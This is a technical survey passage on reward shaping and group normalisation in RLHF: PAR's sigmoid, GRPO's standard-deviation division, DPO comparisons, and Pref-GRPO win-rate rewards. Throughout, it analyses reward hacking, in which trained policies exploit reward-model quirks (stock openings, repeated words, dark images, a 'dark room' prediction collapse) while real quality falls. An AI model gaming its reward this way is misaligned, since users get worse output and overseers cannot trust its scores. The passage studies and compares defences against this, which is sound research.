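DPO did well for such a simple method. It trained for at most a fifth of an epoch and needed a reward model only to plot its proxy reward. It reached a win rate of about 77% with Qwen3-4B-Base and 74% with Llama3.1-8B. It beat the A2C runs on both models, with or without PAR, and also on Gemma2-9B. PAR beat DPO most clearly with PPO on Gemma2-2B.

Part of DPO's lead may again come from the learning rates. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO used 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20 times the policy's rate under PPO and 40 times its rate under A2C. The A2C policy may have improved little because it took such small steps over only a tenth of an epoch. However, learning rates aren't directly comparable between algorithms, and a higher one might have made A2C collapse.

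For someone who already has a large set of preference pairs for ordinary dialogue, DPO takes less computation to try first. PPO with PAR has to beat it by enough to justify four networks and a good deal of sampling. The case for PPO is stronger when the reward model can grade answers to prompts that the stored pairs don't cover, but neither trial tested this. Fu and colleagues list the restriction to dialogue data as a limitation, partly because DPO already works well on such data.

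### How far to trust the judge

With 256 test prompts in each trial, the collapses are far too large to be due to chance. Differences of four or five points between runs that did not collapse could be, so they are not enough to rank PAR, unshaped reward and DPO.

To check GPT-5-nano's judgments, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of answers by hand. Each pair had one answer from the policy and one from the SFT model, and the pairs came from all checkpoints of the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. The policy's win rate was 70.0% and 71.5% according to the two annotators, and 68.5% according to GPT-5-nano. These differences are within sampling error for 200 pairs.

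Agreement on individual pairs was weaker. The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on almost as many, about 75%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 between the annotators and 0.45 between each annotator and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's errors seem to cancel out across many prompts, as they must for its win rates to be accurate.

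The check is limited. The annotators had a stake in the result, and the paper doesn't say whether they could see GPT-5-nano's verdicts, which formed part of each example. More importantly, all 200 pairs came from a run that had not visibly gone wrong. The judge's most important function is to detect when a policy starts to hack the reward, and answers from the unshaped run would have tested that. People also never compared PAR's answers directly with those from another method.

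### A test by another team

No other team seems to have published a test of PAR under PPO or A2C. The closest is *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which used PAR as a baseline when training Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge gave the policies trained with PAR average scores of 0.849 and 0.876, against 0.835 and 0.867 for plain GRPO. On maths, PAR scored half a point lower than plain GRPO with the smaller model and 0.2 points higher with the larger one.

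These differences probably have little to do with squashing. The HH-RLHF rewards came from ArmoRM and were tiny, averaging about 0.05 before training and 0.084 after it. Between centred rewards of 0 and 0.03, a sigmoid is almost exactly a straight line, so PAR only shifts and shrinks the scores, and group normalisation undoes both changes. The maths rewards were 0 or 1. Any increasing function turns these into two values, which group normalisation maps back to the same advantages. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first or didn't divide by the standard deviation, PAR and plain GRPO were practically the same method in all four comparisons, and the gaps between them reflect variation from run to run.

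A sigmoid levels off only if centred rewards reach at least two or three points, so with scores like ArmoRM's, PAR would not protect against high scores. It would also leave almost no incentive to improve, because an increase of 0.03 in the score would add less than 0.01 to the shaped reward while the KL penalty stayed the same size. PPO users need to multiply such scores by a constant before applying PAR, ideally one chosen so that the predicted preferences match held-out human choices.

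### Defences that act elsewhere

Several defences published in 2026 don't change the shape of the reward, so one could in principle combine them with PAR in the same run. Their main experiments don't include PAR, and how well the combinations would work can only be inferred.

One of them changes the policy's updates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy loses much of the gain. Training therefore maximises

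$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ here sets the strength of the penalty. The second term steers the policy towards flatter regions, where the reward model tends to be more accurate. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, the trained policy beat reference answers 59.2% of the time. A KL penalty gave 52.8% and no regularisation gave 44.2%. The experiment tuned the strength of each penalty separately and stopped each run early, which makes it a fairer comparison than the first PAR trial. It used a variant of GRPO, however, so it doesn't show what the method does for a critic.

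Combining the gradient penalty with PAR would need some care, because a saturated sigmoid produces small gradients even where the proxy reward has a sharp peak. The penalty could then be low in a saturated region that isn't safe. The paper raises a related concern that the method might even encourage hacking when a reward has flat but wrong maxima. The two methods might therefore work best together early in training, before the rewards for many answers saturate.

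*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of internal features with positive and negative weights. This one uses only non-negative features and weights, and training pushes most of them towards zero. It also represents both as probability distributions instead of fixed values. The aim is to make the model rely on a few meaningful features and drop accidental ones such as length. On a test set in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 for a standard Bradley–Terry model to 0.12.

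Duan and colleagues also used such a reward model for PPO. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct won 50% of comparisons with the original model on a set of hard prompts, tied 28% and lost 22%. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new reward model, because PPO with an ordinary one might also have beaten the original. The length result is better evidence for the design. PAR could be applied to the new model's scores without changes, since they still follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores can't fall below zero but have no fixed maximum, so a ceiling would still be useful.

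A third approach is to look for hacks during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a sample of the policy's answers every five steps and list any suspicious habits that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every new answer for the listed habits, and the answer loses half a point for each one found. A habit comes off the list once it no longer appears in the sampled answers.

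Tests of the evolving penalties covered clinical counselling and creative writing, using a relative of GRPO. In the counselling task, training on the reward model alone raised a benchmark score to a peak of 3.69, but the score then fell to an average of 3.39 late in the run. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in the run. Without them, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

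Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. This is a good reason to watch for hacks throughout a run, even after fixing the known ones. The same applies to PAR, because a sigmoid would still reward a habit that raises the score by one or two points.

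A combined method would have to change the size of the penalties. A half-point penalty is modest next to raw scores that range over several points, but it is half of PAR's range. As with the length penalty, it would be safer to subtract a smaller amount after the sigmoid.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reduce the influence of answers whose advantage is unreliable. For each answer, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before the advantage changed sign. The smaller that change, the less weight the answer gets in the policy's update. In most of their tests on summarisation and instruction following, this gave a better win rate than the other methods. Their formula assumes that the reward is a linear function of the reward model's last-layer features, which is no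 longer true once the reward is passed through a sigmoid. A combined method could calculate the weights from the proxy rewards and apply them to advantages based on the shaped rewards.

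## Group-normalised rewards in GRPO, alone and with squashing

Several of the defences just described use GRPO or a close variant. GRPO has no critic that extreme rewards could destabilise, and it standardises the rewards for each prompt before updating the policy. It therefore already provides part of the benefit of a squashing function, and one of its steps can cancel much of the remaining benefit.

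### A group mean in place of the critic

For each prompt, GRPO samples $n$ answers from the current policy and scores them all. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, and the policy then updates with PPO's clipped ratio. Fu and colleagues use groups of five.

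GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the group's mean reward, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because the mean reward of several sampled answers estimates the same average that a critic learns to predict. If three of five answers to a maths problem are right, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22.

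The group mean needs no training, so it can't lag behind a policy whose rewards are drifting. An extreme score on one prompt also can't distort the baseline for another. But GRPO has to generate several answers per prompt, and its baseline is noisy. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of five scores has a standard error of 0.45 points. The baseline also gives no information about which part of an answer was good.

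In GRPO's formula, dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective, but subtracting the mean does not. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(n-1)/n$, a constant that can be absorbed into the learning rate.

### Which transforms cancel

Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation, so it cancels.

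GRPO therefore removes the arbitrary offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves on each prompt, without needing reference answers. Linear centring beforehand has no further effect, so the contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues would give the same advantages as raw scores. Min–max scaling and standardising with running statistics would too, provided that all answers in a group use the same statistics. In the PPO trial of Fu and colleagues, min–max scaling came second and standardising failed almost completely, but under GRPO both would be equivalent to using the unshaped reward.

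A sigmoid changes the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, so group normalisation does not cancel it. Three answers with centred rewards of 0, 2 and 4 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 without squashing. After a sigmoid, the advantages are −1.39, 0.45 and 0.94, so the middle answer is now clearly better than average. The reference score also affects the advantages again, because it determines where on the curve the group falls.

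Group normalisation also changes how squashing interacts with the KL penalty. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, and Fu and colleagues' formula standardises only the shaped rewards. The standardised rewards have a standard deviation of 1 with or without a sigmoid, so the same KL weight constrains both runs about equally. In PPO, the sigmoid made the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Comparing PAR with raw scores at equal KL weight is therefore fairer under GRPO than under PPO.

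### What one extreme score can do

GRPO gives the same advantages for the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 100) because they differ only by a factor of 100. The advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three answers and 1.73 for the last in both cases, so the extreme score doesn't make the update larger.

The largest possible advantage depends only on the group size. Suppose one reward lies $d$ above the mean. The other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $-d$, and their squares have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The squared deviations therefore add up to at least

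$$d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}$$

Many programs divide this sum by $n-1$ to get the variance, which gives

$$\frac{d}{s} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

Programs that divide by $n$ instead, as the worked examples here do, have a limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$. For a group of four, that limit is 1.73 rather than 1.5. In the earlier PPO example, an answer that scored 20 where the critic expected 4 had an advantage of 16, or 8.4 after normalisation over a batch of 100.

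An outlier can still do damage by hiding the differences among the other answers. The table shows a group with and without one.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3, 4, 5, 20 | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, 1.72 |
| 3, 4, 5, 20, after a sigmoid centred on 4 | −1.31, −0.46, 0.39, 1.38 |

In the second group, the answer that scores 5 has a negative advantage, almost the same as that of the answer that scores 3. The sigmoid mostly fixes this, but the answer that scores 20 still gets the highest advantage, whether or not it deserved that score.

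*STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes the same weakness: one unsupported reward shifts the baseline and so changes the other answers' advantages. It assesses every answer in two ways and uses both results to estimate how reliable the score is. Unreliable scores then have less influence on the group's mean and spread, and a group with low overall reliability affects the policy less. This requires a second assessment of each answer, but unlike a sigmoid, it can reduce the effect of a wrong score that lies within the ordinary range.

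### How the division undoes saturation

A sigmoid is meant to remove the incentive to raise scores that are already well above the reference. For example, four answers with centred rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have shaped rewards of 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, which differ by less than 0.007. Under PPO, the policy would gain very little by moving from the first answer to the last.

GRPO divides these differences by their own standard deviation, which is 0.0025. The advantages become −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, as large as those of any other group. The next table compares this saturated group with one near the reference score, using this scaling and two others. The last column assumes that the two groups make up the whole batch.

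| Centred rewards | Divided by group's standard deviation | Mean subtracted only | Divided by batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1.41, −0.41, 0.59, 1.23 | −0.33, −0.10, 0.14, 0.29 | −1.26, −0.37, 0.52, 1.10 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 | −0.004, 0.0001, 0.002, 0.002 | −0.016, 0.0005, 0.007, 0.009 |

Subtracting only the mean keeps the flattening. The largest advantage in the saturated group is about 80 times smaller than in the group near the reference, so the policy learns mainly from prompts where it does not yet score far above the reference. This version is called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which Bay and Yearick credit to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues.

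Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the saturated group's influence as the scores climb. Far above the reference, the sigmoid falls short of 1 by almost exactly $e^{-z}$, so raising all four scores by five points makes the gaps between the squashed rewards and their standard deviation both about 148 times smaller. Centred rewards of 10, 11, 12 and 13 therefore give nearly the same advantages as 5, 6, 7 and 8. The difference comes from the constant $\varepsilon$, which at a typical $10^{-6}$ reduces the advantages by about 6%.

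The division removes only part of the sigmoid's effect. In the saturated group, the gap between the two best answers is 0.23, compared with 0.89 for raw scores. GRPO with PAR therefore strongly discourages the worst answer in a group and distinguishes less between the good ones, but it never stops updating the policy.

Optimisers can partly undo the effect of mean-only scaling. AdamW, a common choice, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the rewards for every prompt saturate together, the gradients shrink and AdamW gradually scales the updates back up. Mean-only scaling therefore protects best when only some prompts are saturated. It also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger as scores rise, as in PPO, so the KL weight needs retuning after switching from ordinary GRPO.

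### Small differences and noise

The same amplification occurs without a sigmoid whenever a group's scores are close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55). The first group contains a very good and a very bad answer, and the second contains three middling ones, but normalisation gives both groups the same advantages.

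If the reward model can't reliably measure a difference of 0.05, the policy trains on noise in the second group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the error in a prompt's gradient has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. With the same amount of noise, a group with a hundredth of the variance has a limit a hundred times as high.

Groups with little spread in their scores were fairly common in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A student model learned from a stronger model's answers using GRPO. A critic, which is a reward model trained alongside the student to tell its answers from the stronger model's, scored the student's attempts. In about 15% of groups, the standard deviation of the scores was less than a quarter of the standard deviation across all groups at the same step. The share stayed near that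 level throughout training.

A sigmoid shrinks the noise in a reward model's scores along with the real differences, so their ratio is roughly the same after group normalisation as it would be without squashing. But anything added after the sigmoid keeps its full size. Suppose a run adds a bonus of 0.02 for tidy formatting, which would be too small to matter under PPO, and in the saturated group only the answer with a centred reward of 5 earns it. That answer's total rises from 0.9933 to 1.0133, now the highest in the group, and its advantage goes from −1.64 to 1.72, almost the maximum, so the bonus decides the whole update.

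Right-or-wrong rewards are safer in this respect. If $k$ of $n$ answers are right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$, which for a group of eight is either zero or at least 0.33. GRPO therefore never divides by a tiny nonzero standard deviation, as it can when scores from a reward model are very close but not equal. When the standard deviation is zero, every advantage in the group is zero, and dynamic sampling, part of a method called DAPO, discards the group.

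### The "dark room" experiments

The most thorough evidence that the division can ruin training comes from experiments with agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a July preprint, reports 74 preregistered training arms. Most used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent takes up to 50 steps and earns 10 points for success and nothing for failure. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

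Because success was rare at first, the agent also earned a small reward for predicting what it would see next. A rule compared each prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward at step $t$ was

$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $\lambda$ usually 0.1. Over an episode these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1 in either direction. Next to 10 points for success, that looks harmless. The form also resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but their guarantee does not apply, since the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

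When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same task reward. If the prediction rewards account for most of the remaining differences, $\lambda$ multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels, so scaling a difference of one point down to a hundredth of a point doesn't change its effect.

The program also pooled the rewards of all steps in a group's four attempts, which gave up to 200 values. The bound $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ is about 14 for 200 values, compared with 1.5 for four. When all four attempts failed, Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

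Every run that kept this reward and the ordinary division collapsed in ALFWorld, at all three model sizes. The agent ended up predicting its observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing a task. The final success rate was at most 1% with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the size of the advantages showed no trend across these values. The "dark room" name for this collapse comes from an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

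The table gives the main comparison for the four-billion-parameter model. Each figure averages the last six validation rounds of 32 episodes each, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

| Prediction reward | Treatment of the group | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Divided by standard deviation | 49.5% |
| Yes | Divided by standard deviation | 1.0% |
| Yes | Divided, with all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
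| Yes | Mean subtracted only | 51.6% |
| No | Mean subtracted only | 52.6% |

Removing the division, with no other setting changed, brought success back to the baseline. The prediction reward still brought no gain, since the mean-only run without it did just as well. Removing the division after a policy had collapsed did not restore its performance.

Amplified noise alone did less harm. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values of similar variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not get stuck at zero. A complete collapse seems to require a signal that the policy can learn to exploit.

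A single independent author did this work, and many of the arms used one random seed. The setting also differs a good deal from RLHF on dialogue, where each answer gets one reward at the end and a group of five can't produce an advantage above 2. But the cancellation of $\lambda$ is simple algebra, and it applies to any group in which the main reward is nearly constant, such as a group of saturated PAR rewards. Wang connects this to the first design principle of Fu and colleagues, pointing out that a bound on the total reward does not hold at the level of single steps after group normalisation.

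### Other ways to scale the group

Several papers still subtract the group mean but change the denominator. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* omits the division, and in a diagnostic run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the reward rose faster and peaked higher than with it. The result is weak evidence about reward hacking, because the reward measured was the one used to train the policy.

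*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that, for image generators, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages of low-variance groups much too large. It suggests filtering out these groups, using a reward model that separates images better, or adjusting the standard-deviation term, which should also lower the risk of reward hacking.

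A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRiMS* to train models to reason in fewer tokens. They cut off long answers, so often only one answer in a group of 16 was right. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave a largest advantage of 3.75, the bound for 16 answers. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation halved it to 1.88.

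In the run with group-level division, reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell below 5% partway through. Accuracy stayed above 10% with batch-level division. Bian and colleagues suggest that the inflated advantages quickly moved the policy's probabilities to PPO's clipping limit, after which much of the training signal was wasted.

Batch-level scaling keeps a saturated group's advantages small relative to those of other groups, as the last column of the earlier table shows. If the whole batch saturates, the batch's standard deviation also shrinks and this protection is lost. Raw scores with large offsets between prompts would enlarge the standard deviation and make the advantages needlessly small, but PAR's centring removes most of these offsets beforehand.

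Another option is to set a minimum for the denominator. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a floor of 0.1 when standardising scores that indicate how strongly an answer's internal representation resembles cheating. Applied to PAR, the same floor would leave the group near the reference unchanged, since its standard deviation is 0.23, but would reduce the largest advantage in the saturated group from 1.64 to 0.04.

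The order matters when a run adjusts rewards as well as normalising them. *From Rebound to Remedy* subtracts its penalties for cheating before normalisation, so that the group's mean and spread reflect them. This works for penalties that differ between answers, but normalisation would cancel a weight applied beforehand to all of a prompt's rewards.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* when they tried to give harder prompts more weight under right-or-wrong rewards. They multiply the advantages by the prompt's weight after normalisation. They also note that dropping the division preserves the weight, and that a KL penalty whose strength varies by prompt can have the same effect.

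### Transforms that widen the gaps

Some methods do the opposite of PAR and make the best answers stand out more. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues do this for coding problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. They want a model that does well when it can make several attempts and keep the best.

This method first converts each reward to its quantile among 30 answers from the reference policy, then applies a function that gets steeper towards the top. Because the function is nonlinear, GRPO's normalisation does not cancel it. At the start of training, the quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, so normalisation treats all prompts alike. That changes once the policy improves faster on some prompts than on others.

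On hard programming problems, training the model to do well over several attempts slightly lowered its performance on the first attempt but improved it when the model could make many. Test results are harder to exploit than a reward model's score, so rewarding the very best answers is less risky here. Collecting the reference answers for the maths experiments took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for one training run.

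Cui and colleagues widen gaps in a learned reward. They standardise the scores in a group to get $z_i$ and then use

$$\hat r_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,|z_i|^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

before computing the final advantages. With $\gamma = 2$, a group that scores 3, 4, 5 and 6 ends up with advantages of −1.41, −0.16, 0.16 and 1.41. The best and worst answers pull away from the middle, while the two middle answers move closer together. In a group with an outlier, the transform hides the other answers' differences even more than plain GRPO does.

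That makes the power transform a poor choice for a fixed reward model whose high scores can't be trusted. Cui and colleagues use two safeguards that ordinary RLHF lacks. Their critic keeps training against the student's latest answers, so an exploit should not work for long. An added loss pushes the critic's scores within each group towards a bell-shaped spread, and it cut the share of groups with very similar scores from about 15% to under 2%.

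### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards works as an automatic step size. Gradient methods can take larger steps where the objective curves gently and need smaller ones where it curves sharply. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. The division therefore gives larger steps to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and smaller steps to those it solves about half the time.

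Their convergence bound for GRPO equals the bound for mean-only training multiplied by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation within prompts. GRPO has the better guarantee when this factor is below 1, which means an average standard deviation below 0.4. In one of their runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per question and no interference between prompts.

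The experiments partly agree with the theory. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on school maths problems, all three methods did equally well for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training with the ordinary division scored about 3 points higher than mean-only training on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones, and it also beat batch-level scaling. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three methods finished too close to rank.

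Bay and Yearick describe the same effect as a bias towards extreme prompts. In a large group, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets 44% as much weight as one it solves half the time, compared with 19% when training only subtracts the mean. Across 215,608 maths problems, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient that came from very hard and very easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Extra weight on hard problems is desirable when a checker can verify the answers.

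None of this carries over easily to squashed rewards. Ge and colleagues study right-or-wrong rewards and leave general RLHF for future work. In their setting, a small spread means that a problem is nearly solved or nearly hopeless. In a saturated PAR group, it means that the scores have entered the region where the reward model is least trustworthy, and the sigmoid was meant to prevent larger steps there. Faster progress is good if the reward is right, but researchers squash rewards because they suspect the rewards are wrong.

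Dropping the division can also fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for output format. Ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, this fell to 0%, although the correctness reward rose higher during training. The paper's proposed method, which standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, reached 81%.

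Standardising an extra reward separately makes sense when it describes something the model has to learn, such as a required format, but mean-only scaling is safer for a hint that should stay small. When Wang standardised the prediction reward on its own and capped its contribution, training no longer collapsed, but the agents still finished below the baseline.

### PAR under GRPO

Fu and colleagues ran GRPO with and without PAR on the same four models and dialogue data as their second PPO trial. They divided rewards by the group's standard deviation in every run.

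| Model | GRPO, unshaped | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable, with a mild late gap between reward and win rate | Much the same |
| Gemma2-9B | Mild hacking after about 3,400 steps | Much the same |
| Llama3.1-8B | Win rate falls from 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward rises | Same pattern, but milder; ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Improves throughout; ends at 0.84 | Improves throughout; ends at 0.81 |

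None of the eight GRPO runs collapsed, even though most used higher learning rates than the PPO and A2C runs. For Llama3.1-8B, the GRPO policy's learning rate was ten times that of the PPO run that collapsed. Under PPO and A2C, unshaped training went wrong in five of eight cases, and with Gemma2-9B the win rate fell to zero under both algorithms.

Fu and colleagues take PAR's smaller effect under GRPO as support for their hypothesis that much of its benefit comes from a steadier critic. The result fits, but GRPO differs from PPO in other ways that could each reduce PAR's benefit. It limits every answer's advantage, averages over five answers per prompt, and removes the stronger KL penalty that PAR has under PPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also cancel most of PAR's saturation late in training, when saturation should help most.

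Removing the critic does not remove reward hacking. This is clearest on Llama3.1-8B, where the proxy reward kept rising between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps while the answers got worse. Bounded advantages slow the policy's movement towards a hack but do not change its direction. GRPO with PAR ended 10 points higher than GRPO alone. That is a little over two standard errors with 256 test prompts, so PAR probably helped, and the reason may be that its sigmoid shrinks the gaps between the top answers in each group. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR ended 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

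Both policies on Llama3.1-8B had higher win rates around step 1,700 than at the end, so stopping early would have helped more than PAR did. DPO reached about 0.74 on the same model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO finished ahead of DPO with or without PAR.

Fu and colleagues did not test PAR with mean-only scaling, which would let the sigmoid's flat region weaken the update as intended. Testing this combination on Llama3.1-8B, with the KL weight retuned, would show whether dividing by the group's standard deviation made PAR so much less effective there.

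The advice on squashed rewards in the table below rests on the worked examples and the agent experiments, because no one has yet tested it directly. All the options use the group mean as the baseline. The last, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates before normalising the win rates.

| Reward | Baseline and scaling | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with a mix of difficulties | Group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | Mixed groups never have a tiny spread, and hard prompts get more weight; a sigmoid changes nothing |
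| Right or wrong, with very rare successes | Group mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation | A lone success can't dominate the batch |
| Raw reward-model scores with clear gaps | Group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | Prompt offsets cancel and outliers can't enlarge the update; watch for hacking |
| Graded scores on a fixed, meaningful scale | Group mean only | Large differences in quality keep their size |
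| PAR or another squashed reward | Group mean only, or a floor of about 0.1 on the standard deviation | Saturated groups stay small |
| Main reward plus a small hint or bonus | Group mean only | The hint can't grow to full strength when the main reward is constant |
| Several rewards that the model must all learn | Group mean and standard deviation for each reward separately | A reward with small differences still gets learned |
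| Any reward with a weight for each prompt | Group mean and standard deviation, then the weight | The weight would cancel if it came first |
| Scores whose size means little | Win rates within the group in place of the scores, then group mean and standard deviation | Only the comparisons count |

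## Using pairwise win rates within a group as the reward

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this for reward hacking in image generators. They keep the division but replace the scores with each image's win rate in pairwise comparisons within the group.

For each prompt, the policy generates $G$ images. A judge model looks at every pair and picks the better image, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

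$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}[x_i \succ x_j], \qquad A_i = \frac{w_i - \bar w}{s_w}$$

Here $\bar w$ and $s_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's win rates. An image that beats five of the seven other images in its group has a win rate of 0.71. If the verdicts in the group form a consistent ranking, its advantage is 0.65.

Wang and colleagues target a problem they call "illusory advantage". Reward models for images often give nearly the same score to every image made from one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores magnifies the small differences between them, so training reinforces any small gain in score, including gains that come from the reward model's quirks. In their runs, training with the reward model HPSv2 led to oversaturated images by about step 160, and training with another, UnifiedReward, led to unnaturally dark ones. HPSv2's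 scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation.

All eight images for a prompt started from the same random noise, which probably made them more alike than eight sampled text answers would be, so the problem may be milder for language models.

### Separating the transform from the judge

In the main trial, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. They evaluated it on UniGenBench, a benchmark they built, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro checks images for 600 prompts against one to five explicit requirements each. The model scored 61.30 before this training, 63.62 after the best run that used ordinary scores as rewards, and 69.46 after training with Pref-GRPO.

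Pref-GRPO differs from the score-based run both in using win rates and in using a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. To separate the effects of these changes, an extra run still scored the images with UnifiedReward, but compared the scores within each group and trained on the resulting win rates.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
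| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The change to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench, or 12%, and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval, an older benchmark. The rest of both gains came with the new judge. The 0.70 points are uncertain because the untrained model scored 61.30 in one of the paper's tables and 60.97 in another.

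Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the relative objective the key stabilising factor, based on sample images in which win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. That is a reason to try the transform, especially as comparing stored scores takes almost no compute. But the benchmark results suggest that the judge contributed more than the transform did.

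The kinds of improvement also suggest that the gains came from the judge. The largest gains over the score-based run were in text rendering, from 34.44 to 47.13, and logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. If a reward model can't tell whether a shop sign is spelled correctly, turning its scores into win rates won't help, because the order of the images stays the same. It is unclear whether the new judge did better because it compared images or because it was a better model. Having UnifiedReward-Think score images one at a time would help answer that.

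*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested the transform alone on language models. It kept the reward model but replaced GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values based on rank, from 2 for the best answer in a group to −2 for the worst. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained policy's answers to plain GRPO's about 57% of the time on summaries and 53% on chat, averaged over checkpoints and sampling temperatures. The rank-trained policy also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

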